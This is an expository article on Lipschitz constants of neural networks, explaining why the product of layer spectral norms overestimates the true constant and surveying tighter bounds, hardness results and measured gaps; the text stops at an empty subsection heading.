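# Lipschitz bounds for neural networks: why multiplying layer bounds is loose, and how constraining the whole network helps

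## The Lipschitz constant of a network and the rule for composing layers

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 2, moving the input by one unit moves the output by at most two, wherever the input starts. Researchers want this number for neural networks because trained networks can be very unstable. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too slight for a person to notice could push a well-trained image classifier to a wrong label. If a network's Lipschitz constant is small compared with the gap between its top two scores, no such change can alter the label. Exact constants can be computed only for small networks, so people usually use upper bounds. The upper bound that takes the least computation is the product of the bounds for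 each layer, but it is often far too high. In one ten-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, it was too high by a factor of more than a thousand.

### From a curve to a network

For a function $f$ of one real variable, the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the smallest number $c$ such that $|f(x)-f(y)| \le c\,|x-y|$ for every $x$ and $y$. On a smooth curve this is the steepest slope. The function $\sin(3x)$ has slope $3\cos(3x)$, so its constant is 3. The function $|x|$ has constant 1, even though it has a corner at 0. The function $x^2$ has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because its slope grows without limit, but on the interval from −1 to 1 its constant is 2.

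When inputs and outputs are vectors, Euclidean lengths take the place of absolute values:

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2 \le c\,\|x-y\|_2 .$$

The Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, takes the place of the slope. Its steepness is measured by its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector and equals its largest singular value. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, start from Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function has a Jacobian almost everywhere. $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is then the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the points where the Jacobian exists, so corners, where it doesn't exist, can be ignored.

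A feedforward network with $L$ layers alternates affine maps with an activation function $\phi$, a fixed curve that acts on each entry of a vector separately:

$$f(x)=W_L\,\phi\big(W_{L-1}\cdots\phi(W_1x+b_1)\cdots+b_{L-1}\big)+b_L .$$

The $W_k$ are the weight matrices and the $b_k$ the biases. Biases cancel in a difference, since $(Wx+b)-(Wy+b)=W(x-y)$, so the Lipschitz constant of an affine layer is exactly the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$. The usual way to compute this norm is the power method, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $W^\top W$ and rescales it to length 1. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a number slightly too small to be an upper bound. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give an error term that corrects for this with a known probability. With 128 random starts, the chance of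 failure is below $10^{-12}$.

A convolution slides one small set of weights, the kernel, along its input. It is still a linear map, and one can write it as a matrix that repeats the kernel in every row, shifted along. *Parseval Networks* (2017) does so by way of an unfolding operator that prepares the input for an ordinary matrix multiplication. Averaging neighbouring entries of a signal of length three, for instance, is multiplication by

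$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\[2pt]0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

whose spectral norm is $\sqrt{0.75}\approx 0.87$. The kernel on its own, as a vector, has length only 0.71, so it would be a mistake to read the layer's constant off the kernel. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the constant lies between the spectral norm of the kernel, reshaped into a matrix, and $\sqrt{n}$ times that norm, where $n$ is the largest number of times the layer uses any one input entry. Here $n=2$ and the range runs from 0.71 to 1.

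For an activation function the constant is again the steepest slope of a scalar curve. ReLU, which is $\max(0,t)$, has slope 0 or 1. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 at the origin. Both therefore have constant 1, and both satisfy a stronger condition, the slope restriction:

$$0\le\frac{\phi(a)-\phi(b)}{a-b}\le 1\qquad\text{for all } a\neq b .$$

A Lipschitz constant of 1 alone would also permit a slope of −1. Some common activations have constants above 1. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give about 1.13 for GELU and about 1.1 for Swish. For the sigmoid they give 1/4, where earlier work had given 1. They also note that dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformer language models, has no finite constant over all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Nothing that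 follows applies to such a layer unless one restricts its inputs or changes its design.

### Composition, and the product bound

Suppose $f$ feeds into $g$. Applying the definition first to $g$ and then to $f$ gives, for any $x$ and $y$,

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\|_2\le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2$$
$$\le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\|x-y\|_2 .$$

So $\mathrm{Lip}(g\circ f)\le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$. That is the composition rule with its whole proof. Applied along a network whose activations have constant 1, it yields the product bound:

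$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le \|W_L\|_2\,\|W_{L-1}\|_2\cdots\|W_1\|_2 .$$

The Lipschitz constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. A residual block, which adds its input $x$ to the output $h(x)$ of some inner layers, therefore has a constant of at most $1+\mathrm{Lip}(h)$. When blocks are composed, their bounds multiply like those of any other layers.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

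$$f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2).$$

Its weight matrices are $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(5,2)$, with spectral norm 5, and the row $W_2=(3\;\;4)$, with spectral norm $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, so the product bound is 25. Where both inputs are positive, $f$ equals $15x_1+8x_2$, and the gradient $(15,8)$ has length 17. Elsewhere at least one neuron is off, and the gradient has length 15, 8 or 0. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 17, and the product bound is nearly 50% larger.

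The earliest Lipschitz bound for neural networks that Scaman and Virmaux know of is in a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who multiplied the layer constants to get what they described as a conservative measure of instability. They computed the constants for the eight weight layers of the image classifier AlexNet, using a Fourier transform for the convolutions. The constants range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. That excludes the network's contrast-normalisation layers, which would add their own factors.

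### The Jacobian as a product with switches in it

The chain rule gives a more detailed picture than the composition rule. At almost every input $x$ the Jacobian of the network is

$$J(x)=W_L\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1 ,$$

where $D_k(x)$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the slopes of the activations in layer $k$ at that input. By the slope restriction every entry lies in $[0,1]$. For ReLU the entries are 0 or 1, so each $D_k$ is a row of switches, one per neuron. In the worked example $J=(15d_1,\;8d_2)$, with $d_1$ and $d_2$ the two switches. The weight matrices stay the same for every input and only the $D_k$ change.

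This form suggests a way to bound the constant without looking at inputs at all: let the entries of every $D_k$ range freely over $[0,1]$ and take the largest spectral norm that results. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write $K$ for this maximum and place it between the two quantities above:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le K\le \|W_L\|_2\cdots\|W_1\|_2 .$$

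The left inequality can be strict, since some combinations of slopes may occur at no input. The right one holds because the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and no $D_k$ has a norm above 1. Pintore and Després call the product on the right the "worst bound". Since the spectral norm is convex in each $D_k$, the maximum occurs with every entry at 0 or 1, which leaves finitely many cases, but still too many to try. A network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons has $2^{60}$ switch patterns, about $10^{18}$.

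### What a bound is worth

A classifier gives one score per class and picks the highest. Let $t$ be the winning class, $j$ any rival, and $\rho$ a Lipschitz bound on the map from inputs to scores. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ moves the whole score vector by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. The lead of $t$ over $j$ shrinks fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, $\rho\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ each, so the lead loses at most $\sqrt2\,\rho\,\varepsilon$. If the gap between the top score and the next exceeds $\sqrt2\,\rho\,\varepsilon$, no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ or less changes the class. Turned round, this gives every correctly classified input a certified radius:

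$$r=\frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt2\,\rho}.$$

Suppose the gap is 3 and the true constant is 10. With $\rho=10$, the certified radius is $3/14.1\approx0.21$. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, that covers changing any one pixel by up to 54 steps. With a bound ten times too high, $\rho=100$, the radius is 0.021 and covers only 5 steps, even though the network is just as hard to fool. Reducing the constant doesn't increase the radius if the gap shrinks in proportion. For example, dividing every score by ten divides both the constant and the gap by ten.

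The looseness of the product bound depends heavily on how the network is trained. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that, on an ordinarily trained convolutional classifier, their layer-by-layer bound was an estimated 39.9 times the steepest gradient they could find. The true overshoot could be somewhat below 39.9, since the network may have steeper gradients than the ones they found. The median certified radius was 0.012, while an attack program changed the class with perturbations of median length 0.97, about eighty times as large. The loose bound accounts for a factor of about forty, leaving a factor of only two for everything else. When they trained the same architecture with a loss that required a large gap relative to the bound, the bound fell to 1.42 times the steepest gradient found, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Both certified radii come from a slightly sharper form of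 the test, which bounds only the layers before the last and then uses the distance between the final weight vectors of the two classes.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the constant itself

The size of the gradient at any single point, or the slope between any two inputs, gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, whereas an upper bound must hold for all inputs. In the worked example, testing only points with $x_2<0$ would give slopes of up to 15, while the true constant is 17 and the product bound is 25. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the constants of trained networks in the same way, using gradients at data points for the lower bound and the product of the layer bounds for the upper bound.

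An experiment by Scaman and Virmaux shows how far the product of the layer bounds can be from a network's true Lipschitz constant. They trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on a synthetic function of two variables. With only two inputs, a grid search covers the plane well enough to come close to the true constant.

| Layers | Product bound | Grid search | Steepest gradient at data points | Simulated annealing |
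|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 6.56 | 4.36 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 6.77 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 5.4 | 5.27 |
| 10 | 19,248.2 | 17.1 | 10.04 | 5.77 |

The last three columns are all lower bounds, and they disagree. For the ten-layer network, simulated annealing, a randomised search, stopped at 5.77, a third of the value from the grid. Using 5.77 as the Lipschitz constant would make the certified radii about three times too large, and some of those certificates could be false. The product bound for the same network is over a thousand times too high, but every certificate based on it is true, because a loose upper bound only makes the certified radii smaller than they could be. Szegedy and colleagues likewise noted of their own figures that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, while small ones rule them out.

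It would be best to compute the constant itself. Scaman and Virmaux proved that this is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP. A special case makes the reason visible. Let $f$ be a sum of ReLU neurons without biases, $f(x)=\sum_r \mathrm{ReLU}(a_r^\top x)$, and put the vectors $a_r$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, work from the formula

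$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\max_{s\in\{0,1\}^n}\|As\|_2 .$$

In words, the problem is to choose the subset of the neurons' vectors whose sum is longest. In the worked example, the vectors are $(15,0)$ and $(0,8)$, and the best choice is both. With $n$ neurons there are $2^n$ subsets, and a vector that lengthens the sum in one subset can shorten it in another. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that the problem stays NP-complete even in this case, although the function is convex and easy to minimize.

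Computing the Lipschitz constant is easier when a network has few inputs. A two-layer network with $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs splits its input space into at most about $n^d$ regions, each with a constant gradient, so an algorithm can check them all when $d$ is small. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that such enumeration is essentially the best possible under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. For deep networks, the problem can be hard even with a single input. According to *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant of a deep ReLU network on the interval from 0 to 1 to within a ratio below 22/21, unless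 P = NP.

Froese and colleagues report that approximating the constant within any fixed factor is also NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) contains a similar result for length measured by the sum of absolute entries or by the largest absolute entry. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below a bound that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. All of these are worst-case theorems, proved on networks that encode hard combinatorial problems, and the constant of a network trained on images may be much easier to approximate. But the theorems apply to every fast method, including the linear matrix inequalities that certify a whole network at once. Such a method can give a valid bound for every network, but unless P = NP, that bound will not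 always be within a fixed factor of the true constant.

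## Why the product exceeds the true constant

The product bound multiplies the largest stretch each layer can produce on its own. It equals the true constant if a single change of input makes every layer stretch as much as it can. Usually no change does this, and the bound exceeds the true constant. This gap, or slack, has several sources, each of which appears in a network small enough to check by hand.

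### When the product is exact

A weight matrix $W$ stretches some directions more than others. Its singular value decomposition gives perpendicular unit input directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$, perpendicular unit output directions $u_1,u_2,\dots$, and singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ such that $Wv_i=s_iu_i$. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, $s_1$. Unless several singular values tie for largest, only the top input direction, $v_1$, is stretched by the full $s_1$, and $W$ sends it to the top output direction, $u_1$.

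For two weight matrices with an activation between them, the Jacobian is $W_2DW_1$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes, all between 0 and 1. For its norm to equal $\|W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2$, the change of input must lie along the top input direction of $W_1$, so that it leaves $W_1$ along the top output direction $u$. $D$ then shortens $u$ unless the slope is 1 at every neuron where $u$ has a nonzero entry, in which case $D$ leaves $u$ unchanged. Since $D$ cannot turn $u$ without shortening it, the product is exact only if $u$ is already the top input direction of $W_2$, up to sign, and some input brings the slopes at all those neurons to 1, or inputs exist that bring them arbitrarily close. Scaman and Virmaux state the condition for any depth, which is that the slopes at every activation layer must carry the top output direction of one matrix to the top input direction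 of the next. This must happen at all layers for the same input.

The network $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$ has a product bound of 25 but a true constant of 17, because the direction $W_1$ stretches most is not the one $W_2$ responds to most. $W_1$ stretches most along $(1,0)$, while $W_2=(3\;\;4)$ responds most to $(0.6,\,0.8)$. If the 2 becomes a 5, $W_1$ stretches every direction by 5, including $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The product bound is still 25, but it is now exact, since the gradient where both inputs are positive is $(15,20)$, which has length 25.

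The condition on slopes is harder to meet with tanh, because its slope is 1 only at zero. All the neurons that matter would need pre-activations (the inputs to their activation functions) at or near zero for the same network input.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that the product of layer bounds equals the true constant for an activation followed by any single square weight matrix. The same holds for almost every square weight matrix followed by an activation, because one can solve for an input that brings every neuron to its steepest slope. The product can exceed the true constant when an activation stands between two weight matrices, which happens at $L-1$ places in a network with $L$ weight matrices.

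### Misaligned directions

In the network with constant 17, $W_1$ stretches a change along its top input direction by a factor of 5. The result is not aligned with the top input direction of $W_2$, so $W_2$ stretches it by 3 instead of the maximum 5, for a total of 15. Mixing in some of the second input raises the total to 17, the largest value for any direction.

Scaman and Virmaux designed an algorithm, SeqLip, to remove this kind of slack. Its starting point is $K$, the maximum of the Jacobian's norm over all slopes between 0 and 1. To avoid searching through every combination of slopes, they cut the chain of matrices in the middle of each weight matrix. They write $W_k=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$, where the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the output and input directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_k$ holds the singular values. Then they split $\Sigma_k$ into two equal factors $\Sigma_k^{1/2}$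 and give one to the boundary on each side. Each boundary becomes a separate problem,

$$\max_{\sigma\in[0,1]^{n}}\big\|\Sigma_{k+1}^{1/2}V_{k+1}^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,U_k\Sigma_k^{1/2}\big\|_2 ,$$

and the SeqLip bound is the product of these maxima. The first and last matrices have only one neighbour, so they contribute their whole $\Sigma$.

With two weight matrices, there is one boundary and the SeqLip bound is $K$ itself, which is 17 in the example. For ReLU layers of up to 20 neurons, a computer can try every switch pattern at a boundary, since there are at most about a million. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux search by gradient ascent, which may miss the maximum. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that the result can fall below the true constant, so it is no longer a proved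 bound. When Scaman and Virmaux could compare the search with the exact maximum, the error was at most 1%.

How much can SeqLip save? Let $r_k$ be the second singular value of $W_k$ divided by the first. Let $u_k$ be the top output direction of $W_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ the top input direction of $W_{k+1}$, and define their best alignment as

$$a_k=\max_{\sigma\in[0,1]^n}\Big|\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_{k+1})_i\,(u_k)_i\Big| .$$

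The SeqLip bound is then at most the product bound times one factor per boundary:

$$\sqrt{(1-r_k-r_{k+1})\,a_k^2+r_k+r_{k+1}+r_kr_{k+1}} .$$

In the example, $a_1=0.6$, $r_1=0.4$ and $r_2=0$. The factor is 0.785, which reduces 25 to 19.6. This bound is valid but weaker than the 17 that SeqLip gives directly.

If the second singular values are negligible, the factor reduces to $a_k$. Scaman and Virmaux work out its size when the two directions are independent and uniformly random. Some of the terms $(v_{k+1})_i(u_k)_i$ are positive and some are negative, and the best choice of $\sigma$ keeps the terms of one sign and drops the others. To draw a random direction, draw $n$ independent standard normal numbers and divide by the length of the resulting vector, which is close to $\sqrt n$ when $n$ is large. With $A$ and $B$ standing for two such normal numbers, the sum of the positive terms is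 therefore close to the average of $\max(0,AB)$. By symmetry this average is half of the average of $|AB|$, and the average of $|A|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so

$$a_k\;\to\;\tfrac12\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}=\frac1\pi\approx0.32 .$$

The value $1/\pi$ assumes the on/off pattern of neurons that makes the alignment largest. With every neuron on, positive and negative terms would nearly cancel and the alignment would tend to zero. For a network with $L$ weight matrices, the SeqLip bound is then smaller than the product bound by a factor of about $\pi^{L-1}$, which is about 97 for five matrices.

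This result requires wide layers, slopes between 0 and 1, a single dominant direction in every matrix, and no relation between the dominant directions of neighbouring layers. Training adjusts neighbouring layers together, so there is no reason to expect their directions to be independent. The result also depends heavily on each matrix having a single dominant direction. If the second singular value is a tenth of the first in every matrix, the formula guarantees a factor of 0.54 per boundary instead of 0.32. At ratios of about 0.41 or more, it guarantees no reduction. Scaman and Virmaux present $\pi^{L-1}$ as the best improvement to hope for from SeqLip, and they confirmed it on artificial networks with random directions and 100 neurons per layer.

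The reduction was much smaller on trained networks. For networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, SeqLip lowered the bound from 33.04 to 21.47 with four layers, and from 19,248 to 2,463 with ten. The ten-layer network has nine boundaries, and $\pi^9$ is about 30,000, but SeqLip reduced the bound by a factor of only 7.8. The new bound was still 144 times the constant Scaman and Virmaux found by grid search.

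### Slopes that cancel

Kuang and colleagues construct a network with one input, one output and an even number $d$ of hidden ReLU neurons:

$$f(x)=-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2)-\dots+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_d).$$

Every input weight is 1, and the output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Each weight matrix is a vector with Euclidean norm $\sqrt d$, so the product bound is $d$.

If all the biases equal 1, each neuron with a minus sign cancels its neighbour with a plus sign, so the output is 0 for every input and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases instead alternate between 1 and −1, only the neurons with a minus sign are on for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the slope there is $-d/2$. The output is flat everywhere else, so the Lipschitz constant is $d/2$. With 100 neurons, the product bound is 100 for both networks, but the true constants are 0 and 50.

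Half of this slack comes from ignoring the slope restriction. The slope of $f$ is the number of plus neurons that are on, minus the number of minus neurons that are on, so it lies between $-d/2$ and $d/2$. The product bound uses only the fact that each activation has Lipschitz constant 1, which also permits slopes of −1. With the absolute value $|t|$ in place of ReLU, the network with alternating biases reaches a slope of $-d$.

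The rest of the slack depends on the biases. The two networks have the same weights, so any method that uses only the weights gives both the same bound, which cannot be below $d/2$. SeqLip gives exactly $d/2$. The linear matrix inequalities that certify a whole network use the slope restriction, but they also ignore biases.

The product bound can also be loose for smooth activations, so ReLU's sharp corner isn't the cause. Kuang and colleagues pair tanh neurons in the same way, using $m$ pairs with opposite output weights, and get a product bound of $2m$. The true constant is 0 when the biases in each pair are equal and at least $0.58m$ when they differ by 1. With sine neurons, whose slopes range from −1 to 1, the product is exact if all the biases are zero. If the biases of successive neurons differ by half a period, the output is constant, so the true constant is 0.

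### Scaling between layers

Let $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$, with ReLU between them and no biases. The first output is $0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and the second is $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. The network just applies ReLU to each input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both matrices have norm 10, so the product bound is 100.

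Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha t)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for every positive $\alpha$, one can multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and divide its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ without changing the function the network computes. As $\alpha$ grows for one neuron, the norm of the incoming matrix grows in proportion, but the norm of the outgoing matrix can't fall below the length of the vector of weights leaving any other neuron in the layer. The product bound therefore grows without limit, provided that the chosen neuron has a nonzero incoming weight and another neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight. Kuang and colleagues state as a general theorem that every ReLU network has an equivalent network whose product bound is as large as one likes. The product bound thus depends on the network's weights as well as the function they compute. Two networks with the same output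 for every input could have certified radii, computed from this bound, that differ by a factor of a million.

The same freedom can lower the bound. In $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$, divide the incoming weights of the first neuron by 5 and those of the second by 2, and multiply the outgoing weights to match. The network becomes

$$15\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

with matrices of norm 1 and 17. The product bound is now exact. All of the slack in that example, which looked like misalignment, was a matter of scaling, because rescaling a layer also turns the top directions of the matrices on either side.

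For an activation such as tanh, rescaling the weights changes the network, but the rescaled weights still give a valid bound for the original. The Jacobian contains $W_2DW_1$, and because diagonal matrices commute, $W_2DW_1=(W_2\Lambda)\,D\,(\Lambda^{-1}W_1)$ for any positive diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. The slopes in $D$ lie between 0 and 1, so the norm is at most $\|W_2\Lambda\|_2\,\|\Lambda^{-1}W_1\|_2$ for every $\Lambda$. We can therefore search for the $\Lambda$ that minimizes this product and use the result as the bound.

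Kuang and colleagues ran such a search on a ReLU classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network had three weight matrices and 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and they trained it by gradient descent with momentum until it reached at least 97% test accuracy. Its product bound was 26.78, which rescaling reduced to 21.94 in 31 seconds. They also ran ECLipsE, which bounds the whole network by solving a series of small semidefinite programs. It gave 17.88 in nearly five minutes, so rescaling closed a little more than half of the gap between the product and semidefinite bounds. In other cases, such as after training with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, they report that the two methods gave almost the same bound.

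### States that no input reaches

A bound that lets the switches vary freely also counts combinations of switches that never occur. Take a network with one neuron in each of two layers:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)\big).$$

The product bound is $10^6$, but the network's true constant is 0. The inner ReLU's output is never negative, so the outer ReLU never receives a positive input and is off for every $x$. The Jacobian would reach $10^6$ if both neurons were on. A neuron is called dead if its pre-activation stays in a flat part of the activation function for all inputs. It receives no gradient during training, so its incoming weights stay the same and keep inflating the product unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them.

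Two neurons may also never be on for the same input, even when neither is dead. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$, one neuron is on for $x>1$ and the other for $x<-1$. Each contributes a slope of 1, so the constant is 1. The product bound is 2, and so is the maximum over all switch patterns, because it includes the impossible pattern with both neurons on. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, use an example of this type against a method for two-layer networks that takes the worst switch pattern.

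In larger networks it can be hard to find out which states occur. Kuang and colleagues describe a neuron that reacts to an earlier neuron's output $z$ only when $z$ lies between two thresholds $p<q$:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q-p-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-p)\big).$$

The value is constant when $z$ is below $p$, falls with slope $-\alpha$ between $p$ and $q$, and is 0 above $q$. If $\alpha$ is a million, the network can be a million times more sensitive if some input puts $z$ between $p$ and $q$ than if none does. Finding out whether any input does this requires knowing the range of $z$ over all inputs, which depends on every earlier weight and bias. Computing that range exactly is NP-hard.

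The problem is easier if the inputs stay within a small region. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) bounds the Jacobian for all images close to a given image. It first computes a range for every pre-activation over that region. A ReLU neuron whose range lies entirely on one side of zero has a fixed slope there, so the method can merge it into the neighbouring weights before bounding the rest. For a small region, this rules out many impossible activation patterns. As the region grows, fewer neurons keep a fixed slope, and the bound rises until it again allows for the worst pattern.

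### How far rescaling and free switches help

Rescaling and maximising over the switch patterns remove different parts of the slack. For the small networks above, both results can be worked out by hand:

| Network | Product bound | Best after rescaling | Maximum over all switch patterns | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$ | 25 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
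| $\mathrm{diag}(10,0.1)$, then $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,10)$ | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 paired neurons, alternating biases | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 paired neurons, equal biases | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Two neurons that are never on together | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One neuron feeding a dead one | $10^6$ | $10^6$ | $10^6$ | 0 |

Rescaling the paired neurons can't bring the product of the layer bounds below 100. With one input and one output, the two weight matrices are vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of their lengths is at least the sum of $|w_iw'_i|$ over all neurons, where $w_i$ and $w'_i$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $i$. Rescaling doesn't change any $w_iw'_i$, so this sum stays at 100.

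The same inequality splits the random-direction factor of $1/\pi$ into two factors. When each matrix has only one direction that matters, the best rescaling reduces the product at a boundary to the sum of $|(v_{k+1})_i(u_k)_i|$, which tends to $2/\pi$, or 0.64, for random directions. The other factor is one half, because slopes are never negative and so can't flip the signs of terms to make them all add up. In this idealised case, these two factors account for the whole effect of misalignment.

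### Growth with depth

If a network consists of several blocks in a row, its product bound is the product of the blocks' product bounds. By the composition rule, its true constant is at most the product of the blocks' true constants. So the network's overshoot, the ratio of its product bound to its true constant, is at least the product of the blocks' overshoots. Any mismatch between one block and the next increases the overshoot further.

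Five stacked copies of the network with $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$, each followed by a ReLU, still only apply ReLU to each input, so the true constant stays at 1 while the product bound grows to $100^5=10^{10}$. Even if the product is too high by only a factor of 2 at each boundary between weight matrices, the bound is 512 times too high for a network with ten matrices and about $6\times10^{29}$ times too high for one with a hundred.

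A loose constant for the activation compounds in the same way. Luo and colleagues give a constant of 1/4 for the sigmoid, replacing the older value of 1. For a network with nine sigmoid layers, this change alone lowers the bound by a factor of $4^9$, about 262,000.

In the trained two-input networks that Scaman and Virmaux studied, the product bound was 5 times the grid-search value with four layers and 1,126 times with ten. If this excess is spread evenly over the boundaries between layers, each boundary contributes a factor of between 1.7 and 2.2. The thousandfold overshoot in the deepest network therefore doesn't require any layer to be unusual.

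### Measured gaps

Nobody knows the true constant for larger networks, so every reported gap is measured against an estimate. The real gap is at least as large as the reported one if the estimate is another upper bound, and at most as large if it is the steepest slope that a search has found.

Kuang and colleagues report gaps in earlier work ranging from $10^2$ to more than $10^{20}$. They read the larger figure from a plot by Fazlyab and colleagues for an untrained network with 100 hidden layers. Fazlyab and colleagues drew the network's weights at random from a normal distribution, divided it into sub-networks of six layers, bounded each by semidefinite programming and multiplied the results. The reference for the gap is therefore itself a loose upper bound. The gap is so large because the network is deep. Spread evenly over a hundred boundaries between layers, $10^{20}$ is a factor of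 about 1.6 at each, slightly less than in Scaman and Virmaux's small trained networks.

The figure of $10^2$ probably comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied classifiers with five to ten layers for MNIST and for CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. They compared the product of the layer bounds with their own upper bound, computed around one randomly chosen image. Their bound was far below the product when the region around the image was small. It was higher when the region was large enough for the bound to hold for all inputs, but still orders of magnitude smaller than the product.

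Fazlyab and colleagues also compared their bounds with the norm of the plain matrix product, $\|W_L\cdots W_1\|_2$, on trained MNIST networks with five hidden layers. They concluded that the true constants lie very close to this norm. They treat the norm as a lower bound on the constant, but it is a lower bound only if some input puts every neuron at full slope. For the dead-neuron network, the norm is a million and the constant is 0. The comparison shows that their bounds are close to the Jacobian norm with every neuron on, which may be larger than the Jacobian norm at any actual input.

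Scaman and Virmaux also trained convolutional networks on MNIST. With four layers, the product bound was 174, and the steepest slope that simulated annealing found was 25.5. With ten layers, the numbers were 4.5 million and 107.8, a ratio of about 42,000. Annealing had stopped well short of the true constant in their small networks, so the real gap is probably smaller. SeqLip lowered the ten-layer bound by a factor of 5.4. For their copy of AlexNet, the product bound was 36 million and the SeqLip estimate was 5.5 million, but they did not determine how far either is from the true constant.

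| Network | Boundaries | Product bound divided by reference | Average factor per boundary | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues, MNIST, trained | 2 | at least 1.5 | at least 1.2 | semidefinite upper bound |
| Scaman and Virmaux, two inputs, trained | 3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | grid search |
| Scaman and Virmaux, two inputs, trained | 9 | 1,126 | 2.2 | grid search |
| Scaman and Virmaux, MNIST convolutional, trained | 3 | at most 6.8 | at most 1.9 | steepest slope found |
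| Scaman and Virmaux, MNIST convolutional, trained | 9 | at most 42,000 | at most 3.3 | steepest slope found |
| Fazlyab and colleagues, random weights | 100 | more than $10^{20}$ | more than 1.6 | semidefinite upper bound |

The smallest gap in the table is from 2026, for the MNIST classifier on which Kuang and colleagues tested rescaling. The classifier has only two boundaries, and its true constant may be well below the semidefinite bound of 17.88. None of these networks was trained with a Lipschitz penalty, so nothing pushed the layers towards weights for which the product is tight.

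## Certifying the whole network with direction-dependent gains

The product bound uses a single number at each layer, the largest possible size of the change passed to the next layer. A tighter method uses a matrix that records how large the change can be in each direction. This gives one matrix inequality per layer, and together the inequalities prove a bound for the whole network, even if some layers have Lipschitz constants larger than that bound.

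### Measuring changes with a gain matrix

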